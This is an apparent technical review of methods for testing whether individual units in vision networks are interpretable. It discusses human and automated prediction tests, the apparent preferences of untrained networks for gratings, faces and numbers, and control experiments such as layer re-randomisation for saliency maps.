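By 2023 networks had grown a great deal, and there was reason to expect their units to be easier to understand, since a larger network has more units and fewer things need to share one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the original two-choice test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

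People scored around 80% with dataset examples on all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples throughout. They helped substantially more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, but still less than dataset examples did. The researchers did not use Ghiasi and colleagues' method for transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify, so the results do not cover the clearest synthetic images of transformer units.

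These scores all depend on extreme photographs, because the researchers chose queries from the very top and bottom of each unit's ranking. A viewer with only a rough idea of the unit can score almost perfectly on such pairs. For example, the activation of the earlier unit has a correlation of 0.5 with brightness. If the queries rank about 190th from the top and 190th from the bottom among 1.28 million photographs, a viewer who always picks the brighter photograph is right 99.8% of the time. That falls to 80% for photographs at the 85th and 15th percentiles, and to 67% for two random photographs.

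Zimmermann and colleagues measured the effect on two of their networks by taking the queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation while keeping the pictures the same. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. Only about 12,800 of 1.28 million photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, so these queries still activate it unusually strongly. The units that people found easiest in the original test were not reliably easy with the new queries.

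The fall is much steeper than in the brightness example, where the viewer would still be right 97% of the time at the 99th and 1st percentiles. People's pictures of a unit may therefore describe little beyond its most extreme activations. The researchers considered whether the strongest activations might form a separate group with its own cause, which would make the harder test unfair. They found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, and took this as evidence against a separate group. This evidence is weak, though, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars can also produce a smooth curve if the two sets of activations overlap.

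### Replacing the viewer with a formula

The nine-model study, which used human viewers, cost at least $12,000, and testing every unit in hundreds of networks the same way would cost more than $1 billion. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the viewers with a program that computes a Machine Interpretability Score.

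The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers with several trained networks and compares the lists, after adjustment to match people's judgements of similarity. Let *E*⁺ be the nine pictures that activate the unit strongly and *E*⁻ the nine that activate it weakly. The queries are *q*⁺, which activates it strongly, and *q*⁻, which activates it weakly. If *s*(*q*, *E*) is the average similarity between a query and a set of pictures, the program computes

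*D* = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]

and turns it into a probability of choosing correctly:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−α*D*))

The score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of queries. A value of 0.5 means the pictures do not help, and 1 means the choice is always obvious.

Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16, chosen to match the range of human scores on 5% of the units that people had tested. DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *D* is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 limits *p* to about 0.65. Many of the published scores are above 0.9. Dividing *D* by 0.16 gives values in the right range. For example, if *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to *E*⁺ and 0.3 to *E*⁻, while *q*⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4, then *D* is 0.3 and, with division, *p* is 0.87.

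The formula also rewards elimination. Rearranged, *D* is the sum of two parts:

*D* = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)] + [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)]

In the example, the strongly activating pictures contribute 0.2 to *D* and the weakly activating ones contribute 0.1. If the strongly activating pictures carried no information, *D* would still be 0.1 and *p* would be 0.65.

The score matches human results closely. Across the networks in the 2023 study, its correlation with human accuracy was 0.98. For single units it was 0.80, close to the estimated maximum, which was only 0.82 because each human score came from about 30 answers and was imprecise. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to predict new results. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did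 better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation was 0.85. The program is therefore a good substitute for a human viewer in this test, but its scores also have the test's weaknesses.

The team applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks differed mainly in how many units scored near 0.5, while the best units scored about the same across networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The human study had been too small to show this for dataset examples. Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that each unit has to represent fewer things when a layer has more units, although wider layers may also differ in other ways.

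### Above chance before training

The network only ranks the photographs; the rest of the scoring compares images. For each unit, the program takes the 200 photographs at each end of the ranking and uses 180 from each end as pictures and 20 as queries. Any ranking that puts similar-looking photographs at the same end will score well, even if no network produced it. For example, ranking photographs by how blue they are would give a high score because seas and skies would gather at one end.

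Zimmermann and colleagues tracked the score while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The average score was already above chance before training. It jumped to about 0.93 during the first epoch, then declined over the rest of training as the network became better at classifying images.

The units of the untrained network depended heavily on colour. As the earlier arithmetic for random weights suggests, photographs at the same end of a unit's ranking then share a tint, and a viewer who has seen it can correctly predict the unit's response to new photographs. The picture accurately shows a preference that training did not create.

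The jump in the first epoch does show an effect of training. It came mostly from the later layers, while the early layers showed no improvement. A high score for a unit in an early layer is especially poor evidence of learning, because such units scored about as well before training. The early layers may still have learned something in that epoch, since a unit could change from a random colour preference to a useful edge detector while remaining equally easy to predict.

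Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the later decline reflects the order in which the network learns. It may first pick up simple cues, such as blue for fish, and then replace them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Examples of units whose scores fell support this. Units might also come to respond to several unrelated things, which would make their top photographs less alike. A falling score does not mean that learned structure is disappearing. The network scored highest after only one of its 100 epochs, so choosing networks by this score would favour those that had barely begun to learn. The curve comes from a single network, but the pattern across the 835 trained networks is consistent with it.

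People can often match the photographs at one end of a channel's ranking even when the network is untrained. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* with an 11-layer network. Each layer applies fixed filters for edges at different orientations, then mixes the results with adjustable weights. Participants saw 24 photographs from one end of a channel's ranking and chose which of two other groups, one from each end, matched them. With random mixing weights, they were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

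The researchers then set the mixing weights from 10,000 photographs, without labels, by finding the combinations that varied most across them. Accuracy rose to 87%, compared with 96% for a conventional network trained with labels on all of ImageNet. Before this training, accuracy was already 18 points above chance, and training raised that to 37. When the researchers trained only the last layer and left the others random, accuracy was 60%, lower than with no training. A unit with learned weights can therefore be harder to predict than one with random weights.

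The 68% baseline depends on this experiment's setup. The fixed filters already detect edges, so this network had more useful structure before training than one with entirely random weights, and participants compared large groups of photographs. Even so, the result rules out 50% as the baseline for claims about learning. If people can predict unit 212's responses with 85% accuracy, its picture carries information about what the unit responds to. To argue that training produced this response, a researcher would need to show that people can seldom predict units in the same layer of untrained networks as accurately.

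### Pointing at the feature, and choosing between similar images

Colin and colleagues removed the second photograph so that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants saw pictures of a feature and clicked where they thought it would be active in a single new image. The score depends on how the activation at that point ranks within the image, where the average activation scores 0.5 and the highest scores 1. For example, if 70% of the pixels are below the average and someone clicks on a pixel at the 85th percentile, the score is halfway between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75.

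A vision transformer trained with labels scored highest, at 0.86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 0.80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 0.71. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to locate, with a correlation of 0.91 across six models. However, as in the experiment with covered squares, someone who ignores the pictures and picks the main object may do better than chance.

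*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) again uses two photographs, but its benchmark makes them hard to tell apart. It tests features of sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The encoder represented the two images in each pair as more alike than 99% of random pairs, yet one image activated the feature less than 15% as much as the other. The stronger image only had to be above the 85th percentile of activation, so the benchmark does not rely on the most extreme images. Each test used 1,000 features and five pairs per feature, with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-Terra as the viewer.

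The researchers compared several kinds of evidence. "Top" images activate the feature strongly and have a coloured overlay marking the active patches, while "bottom" images activate it weakly. To make edited images, the program takes a top image, turns the feature down or up inside the encoder, and converts the result back into a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and for ImageNet.

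| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of top images | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top and edited images | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top, bottom and edited images | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

The scores are well below the 92% of the first human study, although the viewer, the networks and the features also differ. Bottom images helped most, raising scores by as much as seven points. The model may use them to identify the feature by contrast, or again to choose by elimination, though similar pairs make that harder.

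The edited images address the dog-and-ball problem because they can change one property while keeping the rest of the scene the same. For one feature, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers but also fitted tail pose or flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which pointed to colour. Adding edited images to the other two kinds improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but never by more than 1.8 points. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited images back through the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

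Pictures were more useful than descriptions of them. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, the language model scored 72.9% when it saw all three kinds of image and 67.1% when it had only a sentence it had written from the same images. Either the images contain details that one sentence misses, or the model was partly matching their overall appearance without identifying the feature.

Every condition included some evidence, so the benchmark does not show how often the model would choose correctly by guessing what features usually respond to. That baseline could be above 50%, since the researchers had removed features that are mostly active in the background, and a model could do well by picking the photograph with the more prominent bird. The differences between rows still show that some pictures are more informative than others, because the pairs stay the same and only the evidence changes.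 But the benchmark has no untrained encoder for comparison, so it does not show how much of that information was there before training.

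## What units in untrained networks appear to prefer

An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on the prediction test, so its units must respond more to some photographs than to others. Random weights can give a unit a seemingly specific preference, such as for stripes at one angle or for faces, and the unit's visualisation may then look like evidence of learning.

### Gratings from random weights

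If a unit computes a single weighted sum with random weights, the image that activates it most looks like television static. Other units apply the same weights at every position and pool the results. Saxe, Koh and colleagues proved in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) that the best image for one such unit is a grating, a clean set of parallel stripes, even when the weights are random.

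Their unit slides a small filter *w* over the image *x*, squares the weighted sum at each position and adds up the squares. To keep the mathematics exact, suppose the filter wraps round from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. Let *x̂*(*f*) be the strength and phase of the wave of frequency *f* in the image, and let *ŵ*(*f*) be the same for the filter, padded with zeros to the size of the image. The frequency *f* is a pair of numbers, cycles across and cycles down, which together set the width and angle of the wave's stripes.

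Sliding the filter over the image multiplies each wave in the image by the matching wave in the filter, which gives *ŵ*(*f*)*x̂*(*f*). The sum of squares over all positions is also proportional to the sum of squared wave strengths over all frequencies. The activation is therefore

*a* ∝ Σ |*ŵ*(*f*)|² · |*x̂*(*f*)|²

where the sum runs over all frequencies. If the norm of the image is fixed, so is the total of |*x̂*(*f*)|². The search can only decide how to divide that total among the frequencies, and it gets the highest activation by putting all of it where |*ŵ*(*f*)|² is largest. An image with a single frequency is a grating. The phase drops out of the formula, so the unit responds equally to the same stripes in any position.

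For a row of four pixels whose ends join and the arbitrary weights 0.5, 0.9 and −0.7, |*ŵ*|² is 0.49 for uniform brightness, 2.25 for one cycle across the row and 1.21 for alternating pixels. The image (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 has norm 1 and completes one cycle, so it gives an activation of 2.25. An image with the same pattern as the weights, scaled to norm 1, gives only 1.91.

If uniform brightness has the largest |*ŵ*|², the best image is plain rather than a grating. Real networks also don't usually wrap round at the edges. Saxe and colleagues prove that without wrapping, some grating still comes within 4*k*³‖*w*‖²/*n* of the best activation, where the filter is *k* by *k* pixels, the image is *n* by *n*, and ‖*w*‖ is the norm of the filter. This bound is weak for small images. With a 6-by-6 filter and a 20-by-20 image, it is larger than any activation the unit could have. However, the wrapped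 and unwrapped calculations differ only near the edges.

Most encoders replace negative sums with 0 instead of squaring them, but this makes little difference. If a channel is averaged over all positions and the image's pixels average zero, the channel's activation is half the average size of the weighted sums, which can't exceed half their root-mean-square. A grating at the filter's strongest frequency maximises the root-mean-square and produces an activation of about 90% of this limit. The preference for gratings requires overlapping windows. The first layer of a standard vision transformer applies its weights to separate patches, so the image that activates a channel most repeats the channel's weights in every patch, and random weights give tiled static.

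A grating can also make a unit look more selective than it is. For a random 6-by-6 filter, the best grating typically excites the squaring unit only four or five times as much as static of the same norm, and other gratings may excite it nearly as much. A unit like this could produce the diagonal stripes in unit 212's picture.

Saxe and colleagues studied why networks with random filters classify images so well. On greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their best random network reached 53.2% accuracy after they trained a simple classifier on its output, while their best network with learned filters reached 59.5%. Training always improved a given architecture, but some random networks beat trained networks of a different design. So good performance on a task is also weak evidence that individual filters learned something.

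### Photographs recovered from random networks

Deep random networks can produce even more convincing pictures. In one method, a program records the activations that a photograph produces in one layer, then starts from static and adjusts the pixels until they produce the same activations. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) did this without an image prior on VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers. With random weights, they recovered a recognisable monkey from every convolutional layer and its rough outline from the first two layers after those. With trained weights, they could rarely recover even outlines from the last pooling layer.

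The monkey in the reconstruction comes from the photograph that supplied the target activations. The reconstruction shows how much information about the image a layer retains, not what any unit prefers. Random layers scramble an image but may discard little of it, whereas a trained classifier can discard details that aren't needed to identify the object. That would explain why the untrained network gives the clearer reconstruction.

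He et al. built their main network one layer at a time, sampling several sets of random weights for each layer and keeping the set that best reconstructed a reference image. In the example where they also tried unselected weights, the random network still beat the trained one.

He et al. also used an untrained network to generate textures, by matching the correlations between its channels to those for a reference texture. The results were almost indistinguishable from the originals, although the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns. An earlier team had got only white noise from a random VGG and concluded that training might be crucial. He et al. suspected that this team had balanced the layers badly, and they succeeded after rescaling each layer's contribution. An untrained control network can therefore fail because its settings suit only the trained network.

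VITAL generates images whose activations match those for reference photographs. Some of the clarity of these images may come from the references and the architecture rather than from what the network learned in training. Running VITAL on an untrained network would show how much.

### Face units before training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported units that prefer faces in an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They drew its weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. They treated each position in each channel as a separate unit, which gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer.

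The researchers showed each network 200 grey images from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, and placed the objects on scrambled backgrounds. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the non-face classes (*p* < 0.001 on a test that compares the ranks of the activations). They did not correct for the number of units tested. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units met this criterion (standard deviation 63).

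If no unit had any preference, about 43 of the 43,264 would reach *p* < 0.001 by chance, and half of those, about 22, would prefer faces. The observed count is more than ten times that, so subtracting the expected false positives would still leave about 228 units.

This calculation assumes that a unit only has to prefer faces to all the other images taken together. Baek and colleagues may have used a stricter rule, because they require higher responses to faces than to images in "any non-face class". Some of their other counts fit a rule under which a unit must prefer its class to every other class separately. Only seven of the units they pictured preferred hands, whereas chance would give 22 under the looser rule, and 961 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes they tested had no selective units. Under the stricter rule, chance would produce well under one face unit per network. Under either rule,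 most of the 250 units really did respond more to these faces than to the other images.

The face units were also sensitive to how a face is arranged. Their responses fell to the level seen for non-face images when the researchers scrambled the parts of a face, or kept its texture but destroyed its layout. Upside-down faces excited the units less than upright ones. Face units made up only 0.008% and 0.047% of units in the first two layers, but about 0.5% to 0.6% in the next three. Varying the spread of the random weights between 5% and 200% of its usual value made little difference.

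Matching brightness and contrast does not remove differences in shape. A unit with random weights can respond to a coarse arrangement of light and dark that many of the faces share and the chairs lack. Baek and colleagues suggest that classes with simple shapes are more likely to have selective units. Across the 39 ImageNet classes with selective units, the number of these units per class had a correlation of 0.59 with how tightly the class's images clustered in the network's activations.

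Results for other objects also make more sense if random units respond to simple shapes than if the architecture favours faces. Among the units the researchers pictured, 772 preferred horns and 465 preferred faces. In *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022) tested nine kinds of household object in the same layer of untrained AlexNets. They found an average of 565 units for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors, but only about 32 for each of the other six kinds. Toilets had more than twice as many units as faces had in the earlier study.

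### Why their pictures look like faces

Baek and colleagues made pictures of what these units appeared to prefer in two ways. The first was reverse correlation with 2,500 images of blurred bright and dark spots, repeated for 100 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. The second, X-Dream, searched for the best input code for an image generator. In each round it kept the five best of 50 codes and recombined and mutated the rest. Both methods produced face-like pictures for face units and flower-like pictures for flower units.

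The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, so at least some of the realism in the X-Dream pictures came from its training, even though the network containing the units was untrained. The spots involve no such training, and they also produced face-like patterns. Every unit used the same generator, so the generator cannot explain why the pictures for face units resembled faces more than those for other units did.

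Selection can explain why some units in an untrained network appear to prefer faces. Suppose each unit is a random weighted sum, and the images vary in 100 independent ways. The correlation between a unit's weights and the average difference between faces and other images is then random, with a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. Among 43,264 units, the 250 with the highest correlations will all exceed about 0.25. A picture of any of these units' weights will contain a faint face, because the researchers picked units whose weights happened to resemble one. Real units in the last layer are not simple sums, but choosing the top 0.6% by their response to faces favours face-like pictures in the same way.

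These pictures, like the colour preferences of the untrained ResNet-50, can be accurate without being evidence of learning. The resemblance measure is also somewhat circular, because the researchers compared each picture with the same 200 faces they had used to select the units.

A face-like picture isn't a reliable sign of a face unit either. The 2022 study *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* tested images that a search had evolved to excite real face neurons. It found that these images caused high activity, but people rated them as looking little like faces.

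### Do the preferences hold for other images?

If a unit prefers faces, rather than some feature shared by one set of face images, it should still prefer faces when tested with a different set. Three later studies tested this in untrained networks and found that the preferences did not persist across image sets.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words, using a statistical correction that limited the expected share of false positives among the units they reported. Even so, 14.6% of the units in one later layer of an untrained AlexNet met this standard, compared with 35.7% after training. But the untrained units' responses did not generalise to a second image set, which was in colour, unlike the first, and contained a wider range of objects.

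Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used a stricter rule. A unit had to prefer its category to each of the others separately, with a *t* value (the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference) above 7. Units in 35 trained networks passed and kept their preferences on a separate set of 80 images per category. None of 20 untrained networks met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. In the methods section, however, they write only that "several" untrained networks had no unit above 7, so a few units may have passed in others. At a threshold of 3, some units in untrained networks passed, but their preferences did not consistently generalise to the new images.

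Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, used the same significance threshold as Baek and colleagues (*p* < 0.001), but required units to respond more strongly to faces than to either objects or scenes. They found candidate units in an untrained ResNet-50, but those units failed when tested on two further image sets. In eight trained networks, units in the final stage passed the tests on both sets.

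These thresholds are hard to compare directly because the studies used different numbers of images. With *n* images in each of two categories, a *t* value corresponds to a difference of *t*·√(2/*n*) standard deviations, which is 0.58 for *t* = 7 and *n* = 288. The table gives this difference for each study, using a close approximation for the rank test.

| Study and threshold | Images per category | Smallest difference that passes, in standard deviations | Result for untrained networks on new images |
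|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues, *p* < 0.001 | 200 | about 0.33 | Higher responses to new faces |
| Janini and Cichy, *p* < 0.001 | 150 | about 0.38 | Preference lost |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, *t* > 3 | 288 | 0.25 | Preference not consistent |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, *t* > 7 | 288 | 0.58 | No network met the criterion |

Baek and colleagues used a threshold much closer to the looser of Dipani and Ratan Murty's two, and at that looser threshold both teams found units with preferences in untrained networks. The failure at *t* > 7 therefore shows that the preferences are weak rather than absent. The two teams disagree instead about new images.

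Baek and colleagues tested their units on 50 unused faces from their own collection and on faces from three other sources, and the units responded more to all of them than to non-face images. The result for the 50 unused faces is good evidence that the preference was not a fluke of the 200 selected faces. The other three results are harder to interpret because those sets contained only faces, so the non-face images must have come from elsewhere. If the new faces differed from the non-face images in background, cropping or contrast, that could have raised the responses. The later studies avoided this problem by using new sets that contained several categories.

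The later studies also have a weakness. Janini and Cichy took one of their two test sets from Prince and colleagues, so the failures are not fully independent. This set shows faces and objects in colour on white backgrounds, which is a large change for a random unit that may be responding to the contrast between an object and a grey background. Trained units kept their preferences despite the change, so training made the preference more robust, but a milder change might have left some of the untrained preferences intact. Showing Baek and colleagues' own units new faces and objects in several matching styles would show how far their preferences extend.

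A unit that fails this test may still have learned something. Janini and Cichy found that candidate face and scene units in early layers of trained networks also failed. Those layers may have learned edges or textures that happened to favour faces in the first image set.

The studies also disagree about how training affects the number of selective units. Prince and colleagues found more than twice as many after training, and the units' average *t* value rose from 6.6 to 13.4. Baek and colleagues found fewer face units after training on ImageNet, and the remaining units had weaker preferences. When they added a class of faces to the training images, the preferences became stronger than before training, but there were still fewer face units than before training. The two teams examined different layers and compared faces with different things, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

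### Units that seem to count

An untrained network can also have more number-selective units than a trained one. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported in 2019 that a network trained to recognise objects contained units selective for the number of dots in an image. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer, 12.8% counted as number-selective in the untrained network, compared with 9.6% in the trained one.

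Each image showed between 1 and 30 dots, using 16 different numbers and three styles. One style varied the size and spacing of the dots, another kept their total area and density constant, and the last used different shapes spread over an equal area. There were seven images for each combination of number and style, or 336 in all. A unit passed if its activation depended significantly on the number of dots (*p* < 0.01) but not on the style, and if style did not significantly change the effect of number.

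Zhang and Wu blamed the small sample. The share in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They concluded that the original claim of a number sense was wrong.

False positives can't be the whole explanation, though, because at *p* < 0.01 chance would make at most 1% of units appear to depend on number, far below 9.6% or 12.8%. The other half of the rule matters more, because a unit counts as unaffected by style whenever the effect of style isn't significant. Suppose a unit's activation differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two styles. With seven images per combination, there are 112 images in each style, and a comparison of the two would miss this difference about 86% of the time. With 80 per combination, there are 1,280 in each style, and the comparison would detect the difference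 more than 99% of the time, so the unit would fail even though its response to number had not changed.

The fall to zero therefore shows that hardly any units respond to number alone, though units may still respond to number along with other properties. Units can pass the test, because when Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to count dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. But at that sample size, the share fell to zero when the new images varied 50% more in object size than the training images.

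The numbers that units prefer distinguish trained from untrained networks better than the share of selective units does. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports many number-selective units in an untrained network, but their preferences clustered at the extremes, and a third of the units responded most to an image with no dots. A unit whose activation merely rises as the dots cover more of the image would also prefer an extreme, since it would respond most to the largest number. After training on objects, more units preferred numbers in the middle of the range. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also reports number-selective units in an AlexNet whose trained weights were shuffled within each layer.

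### New images, sample sizes and many tests

Correcting for the number of tests is necessary but does not address these problems by itself. To keep the chance of any false positives among 43,264 units below 5%, a researcher can divide 0.05 by the number of units. This gives a threshold of about *p* < 0.0000012, or a *t* value of about 4.9. A *t* threshold of 7 is far stricter, so it mainly excludes weak preferences. Prince and colleagues found that units in untrained networks can pass a corrected test and still fail on new images. Correction removes accidents of sampling but leaves real differences between image sets that have nothing to do with learning.

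Larger samples can raise or lower the number of units counted as selective. For example, a unit that responds 0.2 standard deviations more strongly to faces than to chairs has about a 10% chance of passing at *p* < 0.001 with 200 images of each, and about an 88% chance with 1,000 of each. As the sample grows, more units therefore meet a rule that requires only a significant preference. Fewer met the dot study's rule, which also requires the absence of other effects. Researchers should report the size of the preference as well as the count, and use the same images and threshold for trained and untrained networks.

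Testing the units on new images from the original collection helps rule out preferences that appeared only by chance. If no unit truly preferred faces, the 22 selected would still show a difference of at least 0.33 standard deviations on the images used to choose them, but their average difference on new images would be about zero. Images from another collection are a harder test because the background, cropping and style also change. They need to include non-face images in the same style, or the change of style may look like a preference for faces.

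The number of untrained networks also limits how small a *p*-value can be. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20, five random versions of each of four architectures. By the formula (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), comparing one trained network with five untrained copies of the same architecture can't give a *p*-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 copies.

As with unit 212's stripes, a face unit found by browsing should be compared with the most face-selective unit in each untrained copy, this time on new images. Pictures should also be compared with the best untrained example. The best of 43,264 untrained units may have a face in its picture too, so comparing a striking face picture from a trained network with one from a randomly chosen untrained unit would exaggerate the effect of training.

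## Other control networks: randomised layers, false labels and rotated axes

If the stripes in unit 212's picture never appear in untrained copies of its network, training produced them. But an untrained network lacks the effects of the photographs, the labels and every layer's learned weights, so the comparison can't show which of these the stripes depend on. Other controls each remove only one thing, to test whether the stripes depend on it.

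| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | What surviving structure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer re-randomisation | The architecture and the other layers' trained weights | What training put into the chosen layers | It does not depend on what those layers learned |
| Shuffled trained weights | Each layer's collection of weight values | Which input each weight belongs to | The sizes of the weights are enough to produce it |
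| Training on random labels | The images and the training procedure | Any link between an image and its label | It comes from the images or from memorising them, not from true labels |
| Training on artificial noise images | The architecture, the training method and some statistics of photographs | Real objects and scenes | Training does not need photographs to produce it |
| Rotated axes | All the information in a trained layer | The link between single units and particular content | It belongs to the layer as a whole, not specially to the unit |
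| Earlier training checkpoints | The same network, starting weights and data | The effects of later training | It was present by that point, and perhaps from the start |

Researchers can make the re-randomised, shuffled and rotated versions from a network they already have. They have to train a new network to use false labels or noise images, and they can use earlier checkpoints only if someone saved them.

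Shuffling removes the learned arrangement of the weights but keeps their sizes, which training also changes. Suppose training leaves one weight in a hundred large and the rest near zero. A unit with 300 inputs then depends mainly on about three of them, and after a shuffle it depends on a different three or so. With fresh random weights, all of similar size, it would mix all 300. The number-selective units that Jang and colleagues found in a shuffled AlexNet therefore cannot depend on the learned arrangement of the weights, but they could depend on the learned sizes.

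### Randomising the network behind a saliency map

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used re-randomisation to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest map is the gradient of a class output, which activation maximisation also uses to change an image.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* first made a saliency map for a photograph using a trained network. It then replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and remade the map at each stage. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. A second version of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. If a method's map hardly changes, the method cannot be showing what the randomised layers learned.

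They compared the maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed values and one of the absolute values. The others were SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and a correlation between edge directions. Ignoring signs can change the rank correlation a lot. If five pixels have the values 5, −4, 3, −2 and 1 in one map and 5, 4, −3, −2 and 1 in the other, the correlation is 1 without signs and 0.1 with them.

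Gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the layers, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, failed too.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation. The unsigned correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods in effect multiply the gradient by the photograph, so the bird remains visible whatever the weights are.

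Even a random filter can outline objects. In a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, replaces negative sums with 0 and adds up the results, each pixel lies in nine windows. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to the active windows, which are those with positive sums. In an evenly coloured area, the same windows are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some windows switch on or off and the gradient changes. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

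*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports a test in which new networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of these false labels. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these failures may come from the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an accurate map for the trained network should mark it. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, and the two maps would then look alike even if the method accurately showed what each network responds to.

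They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map would look different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell which digits were complete. For a complete digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side and took the label from only one of them. After training, both the guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps marked an espresso but not the baboon next to it, whereas a random network's maps marked both.

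These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network learned. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, without similarity measures, and their tasks do not remove the problem for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where the maps barely changed. The test result applies to a method on a particular network and set of images. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass on their tasks.

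### Applying the test to pictures of units

To run the same test on synthetic images, a researcher would randomise some weights and make the picture again with the same search settings and starting image. But the order of randomisation has to change, because a unit's activation depends only on its own weights and the layers before it. Randomising downwards from the output wouldn't change the unit's picture until it reached the unit's own layer, so the picture would seem to fail the early stages of the test only because the weights randomised so far don't affect the unit.

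Randomising the unit's own layer turns the unit into a random mixture of features the earlier layers learned. Its new picture may contain fur or wheels even though training never gave this unit those preferences. Randomising only the earlier layers keeps the unit's learned weights but applies them to meaningless inputs. If unit 212's stripes remain when its own layer and the earlier layers are all random, they probably come from the search, the architecture or a preference that random weights commonly produce.

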